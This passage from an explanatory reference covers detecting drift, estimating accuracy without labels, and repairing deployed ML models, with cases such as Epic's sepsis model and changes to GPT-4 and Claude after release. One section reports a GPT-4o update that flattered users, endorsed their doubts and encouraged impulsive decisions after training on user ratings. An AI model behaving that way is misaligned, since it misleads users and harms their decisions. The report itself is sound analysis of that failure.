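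The researchers simulated shifts such as added noise, rotated images and a missing class. The table shows how often this method detected them.

| New images | Small shifts | Medium shifts | Large shifts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0% | 21% | 54% |
| 100 | 14% | 38% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 66% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 54% | 76% | 100% |

Shifts that affected only a tenth of the images were also hard to detect. The method found 25% of these shifts with 100 images and 66% with 10,000. A new group of users may start out as an even smaller share of a product's traffic, so a model could fail them for some time before a test like this detected the shift.

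An alarm also doesn't show that the model has become worse. In one experiment, a classifier learned to recognise 100 objects photographed from one side and then received photos of the same objects from the other side. The test correctly reported a shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The method even raised an alarm on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose training and test sets are supposed to be alike. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right, which was also harmless.

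False alarms accumulate when a team repeats such tests every day for every column of its data. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulates 30 days of monitoring with several measures. One common measure, the population stability index (PSI), often raised false alarms when a batch had fewer than about 200 cases. PSI divides a column's values into ranges and adds up this quantity over all of them:

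(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Random variation alone makes the total positive. With ten ranges, a large reference sample and no real change, PSI averages about 9 divided by the batch size, which is 0.18 for 50 cases and 0.045 for 200. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.1 is a warning. At 200 cases a day, a column would exceed 0.1 by chance on about 1.8% of days, so a model with 20 columns would produce about 11 false alarms a month. In the simulation, a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms but often caused real drift to go undetected.

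### Separating harmful shifts from harmless ones

Rabanser and colleagues suggest labeling a few inputs to find out whether a shift matters. A second classifier learns to tell old inputs from new ones, and a person labels the inputs that it most confidently identifies as new. If the deployed model gets many of these wrong, the shift is probably harmful. They estimate that this requires labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the inputs in the sample.

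*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M, a monitor intended to detect when a deployed classifier is failing without using labelled data. D3M learns a range of plausible versions of the classifier's last layer instead of a single one. On familiar inputs, these versions mostly agree with the deployed model. For each batch of new inputs, D3M samples many versions and finds the one that disagrees with the model most often. It raises an alarm if that disagreement is higher than in nearly all batches of familiar data.

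D3M was tested on hospital records with a model that predicted death within 14 days. In the first test, the model was trained on records from before 2018 and then given later records in half-year batches. Its performance barely changed, and D3M raised fewer false alarms than the older methods. In the second test, the model was trained on records of adults aged 18 to 52 and then given records from other age groups. Its performance clearly fell, and all the methods detected the change, so the advantage of D3M on this data was that it raised fewer false alarms when the shift was harmless.

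D3M's detection rate on small batches was less consistent. Given 50 images from a newer version of a standard test set, on which classifiers are known to do worse, D3M raised an alarm 74% of the time. A test based on the classifier's confidence scores did so 12% of the time. Detectron, an older method that needs the training data and extra training during use, did so 83% of the time. With 50 patients from a heart disease dataset, D3M's detection rate averaged 69% but varied greatly between runs.

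All of D3M's versions share the layers that extract features from an image. If those layers have learned to tell cats from dogs by colour, the versions will probably all classify a white dog as a cat, so the monitor will not raise an alert.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Another way to estimate accuracy without labels is to use the model's confidence scores. In a calibrated model, average confidence equals accuracy. But *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) shows that average confidence is usually too high on shifted data, and instead uses the drop in average confidence to estimate the drop in accuracy. If a model had 90% accuracy and 95% average confidence on its old data, and its average confidence falls to 85% on new data, its estimated accuracy on the new data is 80%.

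In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) estimate a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled cases with a method called Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC). Suppose the model gets 10% of its labelled validation cases wrong. ATC finds the confidence score below which 10% of those cases fall, perhaps 0.7. If 25% of the new cases score below 0.7, the estimated accuracy on them is 75%.

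The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after calibration on the old data. "New kinds" means groups within a class that were absent from training, such as unfamiliar breeds of dog.

| New data | Average confidence | Fall in confidence | ATC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon reviews, natural shifts | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
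| ImageNet, corruptions | 8.5 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Animals, new kinds | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new kinds | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

ATC did best in every row, but an estimate that is off by 11 or 18 points could hide a serious failure. The last two rows also most closely resemble the problem of failing slices.

The reason is that confident errors count as correct answers. Suppose photos of white dogs come to make up 20% of the inputs to the model above, and it labels them all "cat" with a confidence of 0.95. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 72%. The share of cases below the threshold also falls, from 10% to 8%, so ATC would estimate that accuracy had risen to 92%. Some methods, such as the one in *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (2024), explicitly assume that a classifier's mistakes mostly have low confidence, which is false in this example.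 Rare classes are another problem, and *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) argues that confidence-based estimates generalise poorly to medical images for this reason.

Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can estimate accuracy without labels under every kind of shift. Suppose the clinic from the beginning of this reference uses a simple model that predicts flu whenever a patient has a fever, and the share of patients with a fever rises from 13.5% to 31%. If the share rose because flu became more common, and 30% of patients now have it, the model is right 87% of the time. But the share could also have risen because another clinic closed and sent over its feverish patients, of whom only about 30% have flu, as before. The model is then right 77% of the time. The inputs look the same in both cases, so a method that uses only inputs gives the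 same estimate for both and must be wrong in at least one.

### Buying a few labels at the right time

An operator can settle such cases only with new labels or other outside information. Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2021) warn in *MLDEMON* that a team that requests labels only after a drift alarm will miss any decline in performance that occurs without a change in the inputs.

One method for monitoring a deployed model's accuracy requests labels more often when recent inputs look unusual compared with earlier ones. It also sets a maximum gap between labels, so it keeps checking when nothing seems to have changed. In tests on eight data streams, including a real email inbox and a set of faces in which more and more people wore masks, it gave better accuracy estimates overall than a fixed schedule or waiting for an alarm, using the same number of labels. Waiting for an alarm usually beat the fixed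 schedule but did much worse on some streams.

In these experiments, each estimate was the average of the latest 15 labels. At a true accuracy of 80%, that gives a margin of error of about 20 points. A team could notice a collapse in accuracy this way, but would need many more labels to notice a five-point decline.

### Rules for impossible outputs

Some errors can be recognised without knowing the right answer. If a detector finds a car in one frame of a video, misses it in the next and finds it again in the third, it has almost certainly made a mistake. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) use such knowledge to write assertions, short programs that check a model's outputs while it runs. They wrote six, none longer than 60 lines of code, and inspected 50 flagged cases for each.

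| What the rule flags | Flagged cases that contained a model error |
| --- | --- |
| A vehicle vanishes and quickly reappears | 96% |
| A vehicle appears only for a moment | 88% |
| Three vehicles overlap heavily | 100% |
| A camera and a laser sensor disagree about a vehicle | 98% |
| A heart rhythm reading changes and changes back within 30 seconds | 100% |
| A face in a news scene changes identity, gender or hair colour | 100% |

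These rules can catch errors that a check for low confidence would miss. In the traffic video, some of the errors the rules found had higher confidence than about 94% of the model's detections.

The table shows how many alarms were right, but not how many errors the rules missed. If a detector overlooks a car in every frame, the car never flickers, so the flicker rule doesn't catch the error. A white dog labelled as a cat in a single photo doesn't break any obvious rule either. The share of correct alarms for news footage may also be higher than usual, because the hours tested were already known to contain problems.

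A fatal crash involving an Uber test car shows how serious such inconsistencies can be. According to the accident findings that Kang, Guibas and colleagues quote, the car's software kept changing its classification of a pedestrian among vehicle, bicycle and other, and so could not predict her path. An assertion could have flagged these changes, but that does not establish whether earlier alerts of this kind would have led anyone to repair the software.

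### A sepsis alarm already in use

Epic, which makes the patient-record software used at many American hospitals, also supplies a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before Wong, Otles and colleagues published an independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, including 2,552 in which the patient developed sepsis.

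The model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At the alert threshold the researchers used, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. The model identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, the group an alert is most likely to help.

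Epic objected that hospitals can adjust the threshold, but that would change the number of alerts, not the AUC. A more likely explanation for the gap is the timing of the predictions. A model can use signs that doctors already suspect sepsis, such as an order for a blood test, and then appear to predict what they already know. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested this at the same hospital in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). The AUC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole stay and 0.62 when they used only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, when they used only predictions made before a doctor ordered a blood culture.

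Ross (2022) reports in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (STAT) that Epic later changed the model and its definition of when sepsis begins. Epic also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it.

The model's weakness at Michigan was probably not due to drift, since the results don't show that it had ever worked better there. The researchers could find the weakness because they had the patients' records, which supplied the labels. A smaller hospital would have had the same kind of records but perhaps nobody to analyse them.

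### Language models that changed after release

When a company uses a language model through a provider's servers, the provider can change the model itself. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. In the first version of the paper, accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

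Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the study had measured a change in behaviour rather than capability. Every number in the first test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither result showed much ability to tell primes from other numbers. The June version had also begun to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running, but the study had not checked whether the code was otherwise correct.

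Chen and colleagues later added numbers that aren't prime and still found that accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. They attributed part of the drop to a change in behaviour again, as the June version was less likely to follow requests to reason step by step. The distinction matters less to an operator than to a researcher. If a product sends GPT-4's code straight to another program, the new formatting breaks the product even if the code has improved. The operator can find this out only by rerunning its own tests, since the provider doesn't know what every customer's software requires.

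In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that caused the model to flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. Users posted examples within days, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update about three days after completing the release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the failure, reports that the update had done well on the company's standard tests and that users in a small live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway.

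OpenAI thinks one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The live comparison gave no warning for a similar reason. People often like being flattered, so the fault raised the measure that was meant to catch a bad update. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when the numbers look good.

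Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the servers that run Claude, its language model.

| Fault | Start in 2025 | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | Worse answers, for 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour |
| A wrong setting on some servers | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers |
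| A compiler bug in the step that selects the next word | 25 August | The model sometimes dropped the most likely word |

Users noticed the decline first, but their complaints were hard to interpret because the three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different machines. Anthropic's tests had not shown the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had seen the problem. The company corrected the faults during September.

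The first fault created a failing slice that no search of the conversations could have described, because the affected requests were linked by the server that handled them. This is a real case of the problem in the web form example, where no column records the faulty form. The average also hid how unevenly the errors affected users. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users received repeated bad answers while others received none. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

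### What practitioners report

Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, interviewed 18 engineers who maintained models for products such as chatbots and self-driving cars. Many relied on simple precautions. They retrained often, kept an older model as a fallback, put hand-written rules around the model's outputs and took turns on call. They also complained about alert fatigue. Data checks raised so many alarms about problems with no visible effect on the product that people began to ignore them, as the arithmetic for PSI would predict.

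The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a broader survey, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). It draws on 87 papers and three workshops. About 200 outside experts took part, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies. The report sorts monitoring into six categories.

| Category | Question |
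| --- | --- |
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? |
| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? |

Most of the methods in this reference fall under functionality, where the paper identifies two gaps that have received too little attention. Teams lack tools for comparing models systematically, and established baselines and thresholds for deciding when a model has become worse. The second gap limits every method above. If a hospital has no record of a model's initial accuracy on its own patients, it can't tell whether the model has become worse or never worked well there.

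The paper lists drift as a separate barrier. One workshop participant asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" Other barriers are the shortage of reliable labels and the effort of tracking a system over long periods.

The field cases don't fit neatly into one category. Anthropic's faults were operational, but users saw them as a loss of quality. Rao and colleagues note that such faults are hard to trace when logs are scattered across many machines. They place flattery under human factors, a category that made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature. Workshop participants doubted that pop-up surveys would help, because people tend to ignore them or answer only when they are unhappy. At OpenAI, by contrast, users' approval contributed to the fault.

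The study collects opinions and doesn't measure how common each problem is. Basic questions about practice also remain open, including how often systems should be monitored, according to NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of the study.

### Legal duties to monitor

In the European Union, Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime. This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that a new law has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA)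 requires manufacturers of medical devices to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, as well as malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. However, a slow loss of accuracy may never produce an event that someone recognises as reportable. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use.

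### Failures that go unreported

People noticed all four of the hospital and language-model failures described above, and none of the published accounts credits an automatic drift alarm. This doesn't show that such alarms don't work, because companies have little reason to publish accounts of faults they caught before customers were affected.

Failures that nobody catches leave even fewer records. Millions of people use ChatGPT and Claude, and they can complain in public when an answer is obviously strange. But a loan applicant wrongly rejected by a bank's model sees only the rejection, and the bank never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Participants in the NIST workshops said that organisations have little incentive to report incidents, and one observed that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. The known cases therefore come mostly from large organisations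 and involve faults that outsiders could see. They show that such failures happen and that particular tests missed them, but not how often deployed models fail.

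## Experiments on repairing and updating models

Once developers know that a classifier fails on white dogs, the obvious repair is to retrain it on more pictures of white dogs. The study of crowdsourced failure reports gives some evidence that this works, since extra photos aimed at the reported weaknesses usually improved the glasses detector more than ordinary photos did.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) uses a formula for another purpose that also gives a rough idea of how much data a slice needs. Models do better on their training examples than on new ones, and the gap is usually larger for small groups. The formula estimates this gap as *C*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of training examples in the group and *C* is a constant the developer tunes. Quadrupling the number of examples should therefore halve the gap.

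In the Waterbirds data, only 56 of the 4,795 training photos show water birds on land. For this group, the smallest, one model's accuracy was 15.4 percentage points lower on new photos than on training photos, while the gap for the largest group was 1.0 point. If the formula held exactly, adding 168 photos of water birds on land would cut the smallest group's gap to 7.7 points. Nobody tested this prediction, and it assumes that the gap is caused by a shortage of examples. Collecting more labels would not help if the cause were consistent labelling errors, such as annotators labelling white dogs as cats.

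### Training for the worst group

For a rare disease, new examples may not exist. A team can instead change the goal of training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a small group has little influence on it. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

minimise over θ: the maximum over groups *g* of (average loss on group *g* with parameters θ)

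Suppose one set of parameters gives a loss of 0.1 on 95% of the examples and 2.0 on the other 5%, and a second set gives 0.3 and 0.5. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so the first set is better by that measure, with an average of 0.195 compared with 0.31. Under group DRO the second set is better, because the loss on its worst group is 0.5 instead of 2.0.

The algorithm gives each group a weight, repeatedly multiplies it by e^(step size × the group's loss) during training, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If two groups start at 0.5 each and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2, a step size of 0.1 changes their weights to 0.475 and 0.525. The group with the higher loss then has more influence on the next parameter update.

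At first this made little difference on two of the three datasets that Sagawa and colleagues tried. Large networks can get nearly every training example right, so the training loss is close to zero in every group, leaving no worst group to emphasise. For a network that identified hair colour in celebrity portraits, accuracy on the worst group was 41.1% with either kind of training.

Group DRO worked much better when the researchers stopped the network from fitting its training examples perfectly, either by penalising large parameters or by ending training early. On Waterbirds, a strong penalty raised its worst-group accuracy from 76.9% to 84.6%. The same penalty lowered the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training from 60.0% to 21.3%, because when a network can't fit every example, its errors fall first on the rare group.

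The table shows the results after tuning each method. "Equal sampling" is a simpler remedy that draws training examples from every group equally often. On the third dataset, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| | Average accuracy: ordinary | Equal sampling | Group DRO | Worst group: ordinary | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
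| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Equal sampling does nearly as well as group DRO on the images but worse than ordinary training on the sentences. Equal sampling accounts for how rare a group is, but not for how hard the group is to learn.

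The small drop in average accuracy amounts to many more errors. In 10,000 photos with the same mix as the Waterbirds training data, a model trained the ordinary way would make about 300 errors, and one trained with group DRO about 650. About 117 of those photos would show water birds on land. If that was the worst group, group DRO would remove about 30 errors there and add about 380 elsewhere. This could be a good trade if errors on the rare group are dangerous or if its share of the inputs is likely to grow, but it probably isn't for an app that names birds for hobbyists.

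Group DRO also requires a group label for every training example. A slice discovery method may find a failing slice among a few thousand validation photos, but someone then has to identify the slice's members in the training set, which can be far larger. The three datasets came with these labels or the means to create them, and Sagawa and colleagues knew in advance which misleading link the model would learn.

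### AugMix

To prepare a classifier for blur or fog, developers can distort its training photos. A network that trains on one distortion tends to memorise it, so Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, try to make the distortions as varied as possible without ruining the picture. Their method works as follows:

1. Make three copies of a training photo.
2. Apply a random chain of one to three simple changes to each copy, such as a rotation or a shift, each at a random strength.
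3. Average the three results, pixel by pixel, with random weights that add up to 1.
4. Blend that average with the original photo in a random proportion.
5. Repeat the first four steps to make a second distorted version.
6. Train the network to classify the original correctly and to give similar predictions for the original and both distorted versions.

A long chain of changes can make a photo unrecognisable. Averaging several short chains and blending in the original adds variety while keeping the content. The last step uses this loss:

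loss = classification loss on the original + λ × JS

Here λ sets how much agreement counts, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the three predictions are from their average:

JS = average over the three predictions of [sum over classes of *p* × ln(*p* / average *p*)]

Suppose the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for the original, 0.9 for the first distorted version and 0.3 for the second, with the rest going to "cat". The average for "dog" is 0.7 and JS is 0.19. If all three predictions were the same, JS would be 0.

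Hendrycks and colleagues left noise, blur and changes to contrast, colour, brightness or sharpness out of AugMix's training distortions because these overlap with ImageNet-C's corruptions. AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) from 80.6 to 68.4, with improvements on all 15 corruptions. The error on clean photos also fell, from 23.9% to 22.4%. AutoAugment, another set of training distortions, did better on pixelated photos, with a corruption error of 57 compared with 69 for AugMix.

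The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. This table shows the results for one network on CIFAR-10-C, the benchmark of small corrupted images.

| Training | Error |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 26.9% |
| One random chain of changes | 17.0% |
| One random chain, with the agreement term | 14.7% |
| Mixed chains, without the agreement term | 13.1% |
| Full AugMix | 11.2% |

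Random variety alone accounts for nearly two-thirds of the gain. AugMix also made confidence scores more reliable, which matters to operators who accept answers above a confidence threshold. Averaged over four networks, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy on CIFAR-10-C fell from 23.0 to 8.5 points.

### Adapting to incoming images

AugMix has to anticipate the damage before release. Test-time adaptation uses the damaged images themselves, without labels, once the model is running.

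The simplest version changes only the network's normalisation. Many image networks rescale the values inside each layer by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. In use, the network normally takes both figures from its training data. Fog or noise shifts the values inside the network, so the old figures no longer fit. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, combine them with figures from the incoming images:

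new mean = (*N* × training mean + *n* × incoming mean) / (*N* + *n*)

The number of incoming images is *n*, and *N* sets how much the training data counts. If a value averages 2.0 in training and 1.0 in fog, and *N* is 16, then 8 foggy images move the mean to 1.67 and 48 move it to 1.25. The variance, the square of the standard deviation, changes in the same way.

This lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 71.4 with a single image, to 65.0 with batches of eight, and to 62.2 with all the images of a given corruption. It also added to the gain from better training, lowering the mCE of a network trained with AugMix from 65.3 to 51.0.

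Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, also train part of the network on the incoming images. With no labels to learn from, Tent lowers the entropy of the predictions:

entropy = −(sum over classes of *p* × ln *p*)

Tent updates a network without labels by lowering the entropy of its predictions, which makes them more confident. For example, a prediction of 50% cat and 50% dog has an entropy of 0.69, while one of 90% cat and 10% dog has an entropy of 0.33. The idea is that confident predictions are usually right, so they can stand in for labels. After each batch, Tent slightly adjusts the scales and shifts that the network applies after normalisation, which make up less than 1% of its parameters.

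The table puts the early ImageNet-C results for ResNet-50 side by side, as plain error rates.

| Method | Average error on ImageNet-C |
| --- | --- |
| No repair | 60.8% |
| AugMix | 51.7% |
| New normalisation figures | 49.9% |
| Tent | 44.0% |

These were large gains in 2020, but they came from networks trained on ImageNet alone. Schneider and colleagues also tested two networks first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. New normalisation figures barely changed the mCE of one (from 51.7 to 51.6) and worsened that of the other (from 45.7 to 47.3). DINOv3 achieved its very low mCE without adapting to the corrupted images.

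The benchmark also suits the method unusually well, because every image in a batch has the same type of damage at the same severity. This is realistic for a factory camera with a dirty lens or a car in a sandstorm, but less so for an app that receives customers' photos from thousands of different phones.

Tent also can't distinguish confident errors from confident correct answers. When Wang and colleagues used it to adapt a network trained on handwritten digits to photos of house numbers, the error rate rose from 71.3% to 79.8%. Most of the network's predictions were already wrong, so making it more confident probably reinforced its mistakes. The white dog that a classifier confidently labels as a cat would pose the same problem.

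### Collapse over long streams

Early tests of Tent restarted it from the original network for each type and severity of corruption. A deployed model has no such restart points. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, therefore built streams of 7.5 million images, ten times as long as the earlier standard. Each image has two corruptions, and over the stream one slowly fades as the other grows, as when fog turns to rain. The mix keeps the difficulty constant for an unadapted ResNet-50, so any decline in accuracy comes from the adaptation.

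Press and colleagues define collapse as accuracy falling below that of the unadapted network. They compared existing methods with a very simple one, RDumb, which adapts the network but restores its original parameters after every 1,000 batches, or 64,000 images. The table shows average accuracy over the whole stream. ETA and EATA refine Tent by ignoring uncertain and repetitive predictions, and EATA also penalises moving far from the original parameters. CoTTA restores a small random share of the parameters at every step.

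| Method | Shorter stream | Long, easy | Long, medium | Long, hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New normalisation figures | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

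ETA was second best on the shorter stream but almost useless on the medium and hard ones, so a team that ran only the shorter test could have released it. RDumb uses the same loss as ETA, so the difference between ETA's 1.1% and RDumb's 38.9% on the medium stream comes almost entirely from the resets.

Re-estimating the normalisation statistics never caused a collapse. The network computes them afresh for each batch, so a bad batch can't affect later ones. Tent's changes accumulate, and if the network gets slightly worse, Tent bases the next update on those worse predictions.

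EATA worked well with ResNet-50 but not with every network. On the medium stream, a vision transformer, which is a newer design, scored 38.5% with EATA, 42.0% without adaptation and 50.2% with RDumb. EATA beat RDumb on two of the nine networks tested, by less than half a percentage point each time.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that collapse also occurs in newer methods and on shifts other than corruptions, including the artwork and toys of ImageNet-R. It criticises RDumb because accuracy drops sharply after each reset and the best reset interval probably differs from case to case. The paper reports that its own method performs about as well without any setting to tune.

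Adapting a network in use also creates a practical problem for operators, because the network soon differs from the version the team tested before release, and nobody has checked the new one. The resets at least return it regularly to a tested version.

### Repairing a vision-language model

In many vision-language models, one network turns an image into a list of patches, each represented by numbers, and a language model processes them together with the question. Training usually rewards only the right answer in text, so the language model may make poor use of the patches. Parikh, Fein-Ashley and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, add a second training task. They add random noise to about 10% of the patches and blank out another 2%, then train the model to recover the original patches from one of its middle layers. This task is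 used only in training, so the finished model runs as fast as before.

The noise affects the patches inside the model, not the image, so the model doesn't train on the corruptions used in the later test. Across three models and 18 sets of questions with clean images, the new training improved 50 of the 54 results. One stayed the same and three got slightly worse, two of them on MME, a test of yes-or-no questions.

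Parikh and colleagues then applied noise, blur, weather and digital damage at ImageNet-C's highest severity. Their tables for two of the models show a gain on all 11 question sets under every kind of damage. The table below gives some results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B under blur.

| Questions about | Clean: ordinary | Clean: denoising | Blurred: ordinary | Blurred: denoising |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
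| Everyday scenes (GQA) | 60.2% | 64.6% | 51.1% | 57.9% |
| Mixed subjects (MMStar) | 61.3% | 62.5% | 42.0% | 42.7% |
| Text in photos (TextVQA) | 81.8% | 83.7% | 33.9% | 35.9% |
| Charts (ChartQA) | 83.0% | 85.4% | 22.7% | 24.6% |

Every score on blurred images improved, but only the first row shows a clear gain in robustness, with the loss from blur shrinking from 9.1 to 6.7 points. For text in photos, the loss only went from 47.9 to 47.8, so the model reads blurred text slightly better only because it reads all text slightly better. Severe blur may also make small print unreadable to anyone, which no training method can fix.

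The gains were more convincing for an older model, LLaVA-1.5, whose drop in score under noise on MMStar shrank from 4.2 to 1.5 points. However, differences of about a point are hard to interpret. On one set of expert questions, LLaVA-1.5 with the new training scored 36.2% on clean images and 37.3% on very noisy ones, even though noise is unlikely to have made the questions easier.

### Cases that an update breaks

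Any of these training repairs produces a new version of the model, which will get some cases wrong that the old version got right. Each such case is called a negative flip.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version right | 860 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 |

Suppose an update raises a model's accuracy on 1,000 cases from 90% to 92%, but the new model gets 40 cases wrong that the old one got right. Of the 900 answers that were correct before the update, 860 stay correct, or 95.6%. Bansal and colleagues (2019) use this share to measure an update's backward compatibility. An update that reached 92% by fixing 20 cases and breaking none would have a backward compatibility of 100%.

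The difference matters because people learn when they can rely on a model. A doctor who has found that a model is always right about one kind of scan may stop checking those scans. If the 40 negative flips are all scans of that kind, the doctor could make worse decisions with the more accurate version. Software that relies on the old version's answers can fail for the same reason.

In *Model ChangeLists*, Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues (2024) studied six real updates to models that companies offer through their servers. Three of the models tag objects in photos, and the researchers compared their answers from November 2020 and February 2022. Google's update raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points over about 1.6 million pairs of an image and a possible tag. The variation they report implies that the update fixed about 1.8% of the answers and broke about 1.1%.

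A ChangeList names the slices where an update made the model better or worse. To create one, Eyuboglu and colleagues adapted Domino to group cases in which the two versions differ, and people then checked and corrected the descriptions. For the three photo services they found 113 slices, and performance changed significantly on 103 of them in at least one service, even after a correction for the number of tests. These are some of the drops in Google's accuracy:

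| Object | Slice | Drop in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop sign | All photos with one | Over 60 |
| Person | Playing baseball | 40.9 |
| Person | Skiing or snowboarding | 20.8 |
| Person | Black-and-white photos | 17.7 |

A newspaper that uses the service to search its archive would care far more about the last row than about the average gain of 0.7 points.

The researchers count 63 significant declines on a slice across the three services. They present these as cases where an update harmed a slice while helping overall, but one service, EveryPixel, became slightly worse overall, so some of the 63 may just reflect a worse model. The slices also explain only 5% to 17% of the total change, depending on the service. Most of the flips are outside any slice that the search could describe, so a customer can use a ChangeList to find some problems but not to certify that an update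 is safe.

The other three updates, all from 2022, were to language models that answered 4,470 questions. Every update raised the average score, which gives partial credit for matching words. OpenAI's update to GPT-3 improved 21.2% of the answers and worsened 14%. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores rose by 0.15 on geography and fell by 0.05 on basketball. However, the basketball slice contained only 57 questions, and none of the language models' declines was statistically significant. The study shows that the updates worsened many individual answers, but it does not establish that they lowered performance on any particular subject.

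Eyuboglu and colleagues also showed a ChangeList to eight people who build or use such services. All eight said it could persuade them not to adopt an update, although some doubted that providers would keep the old version available. One developer said that his project had no test set of its own and that people probably overestimate how good companies' internal test sets are.

### Testing a repair

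A team should first test both the old and the repaired model on new examples from the failing slice, which were not used to find the slice or to retrain the model. Chance may have inflated the old model's error rate on the examples that revealed the slice. Suppose the old model was wrong on 50% of those examples but is wrong on 40% of the new ones. If the repaired model is wrong on 30% of the new ones, the repair has lowered the error rate by 10 percentage points, not 20.

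Comparing the versions case by case also helps a team estimate how certain the gain is. Cases where both versions are right or both are wrong don't affect the difference, and the margin of error on the net gain is about twice the square root of the number of cases that changed. In the example with 1,000 cases, 100 changed, so the net gain of 20 cases has a margin of error of about 20. The improvement from 90% to 92% is therefore barely distinguishable from chance, and a team might not want to break 40 working cases for such an uncertain gain.

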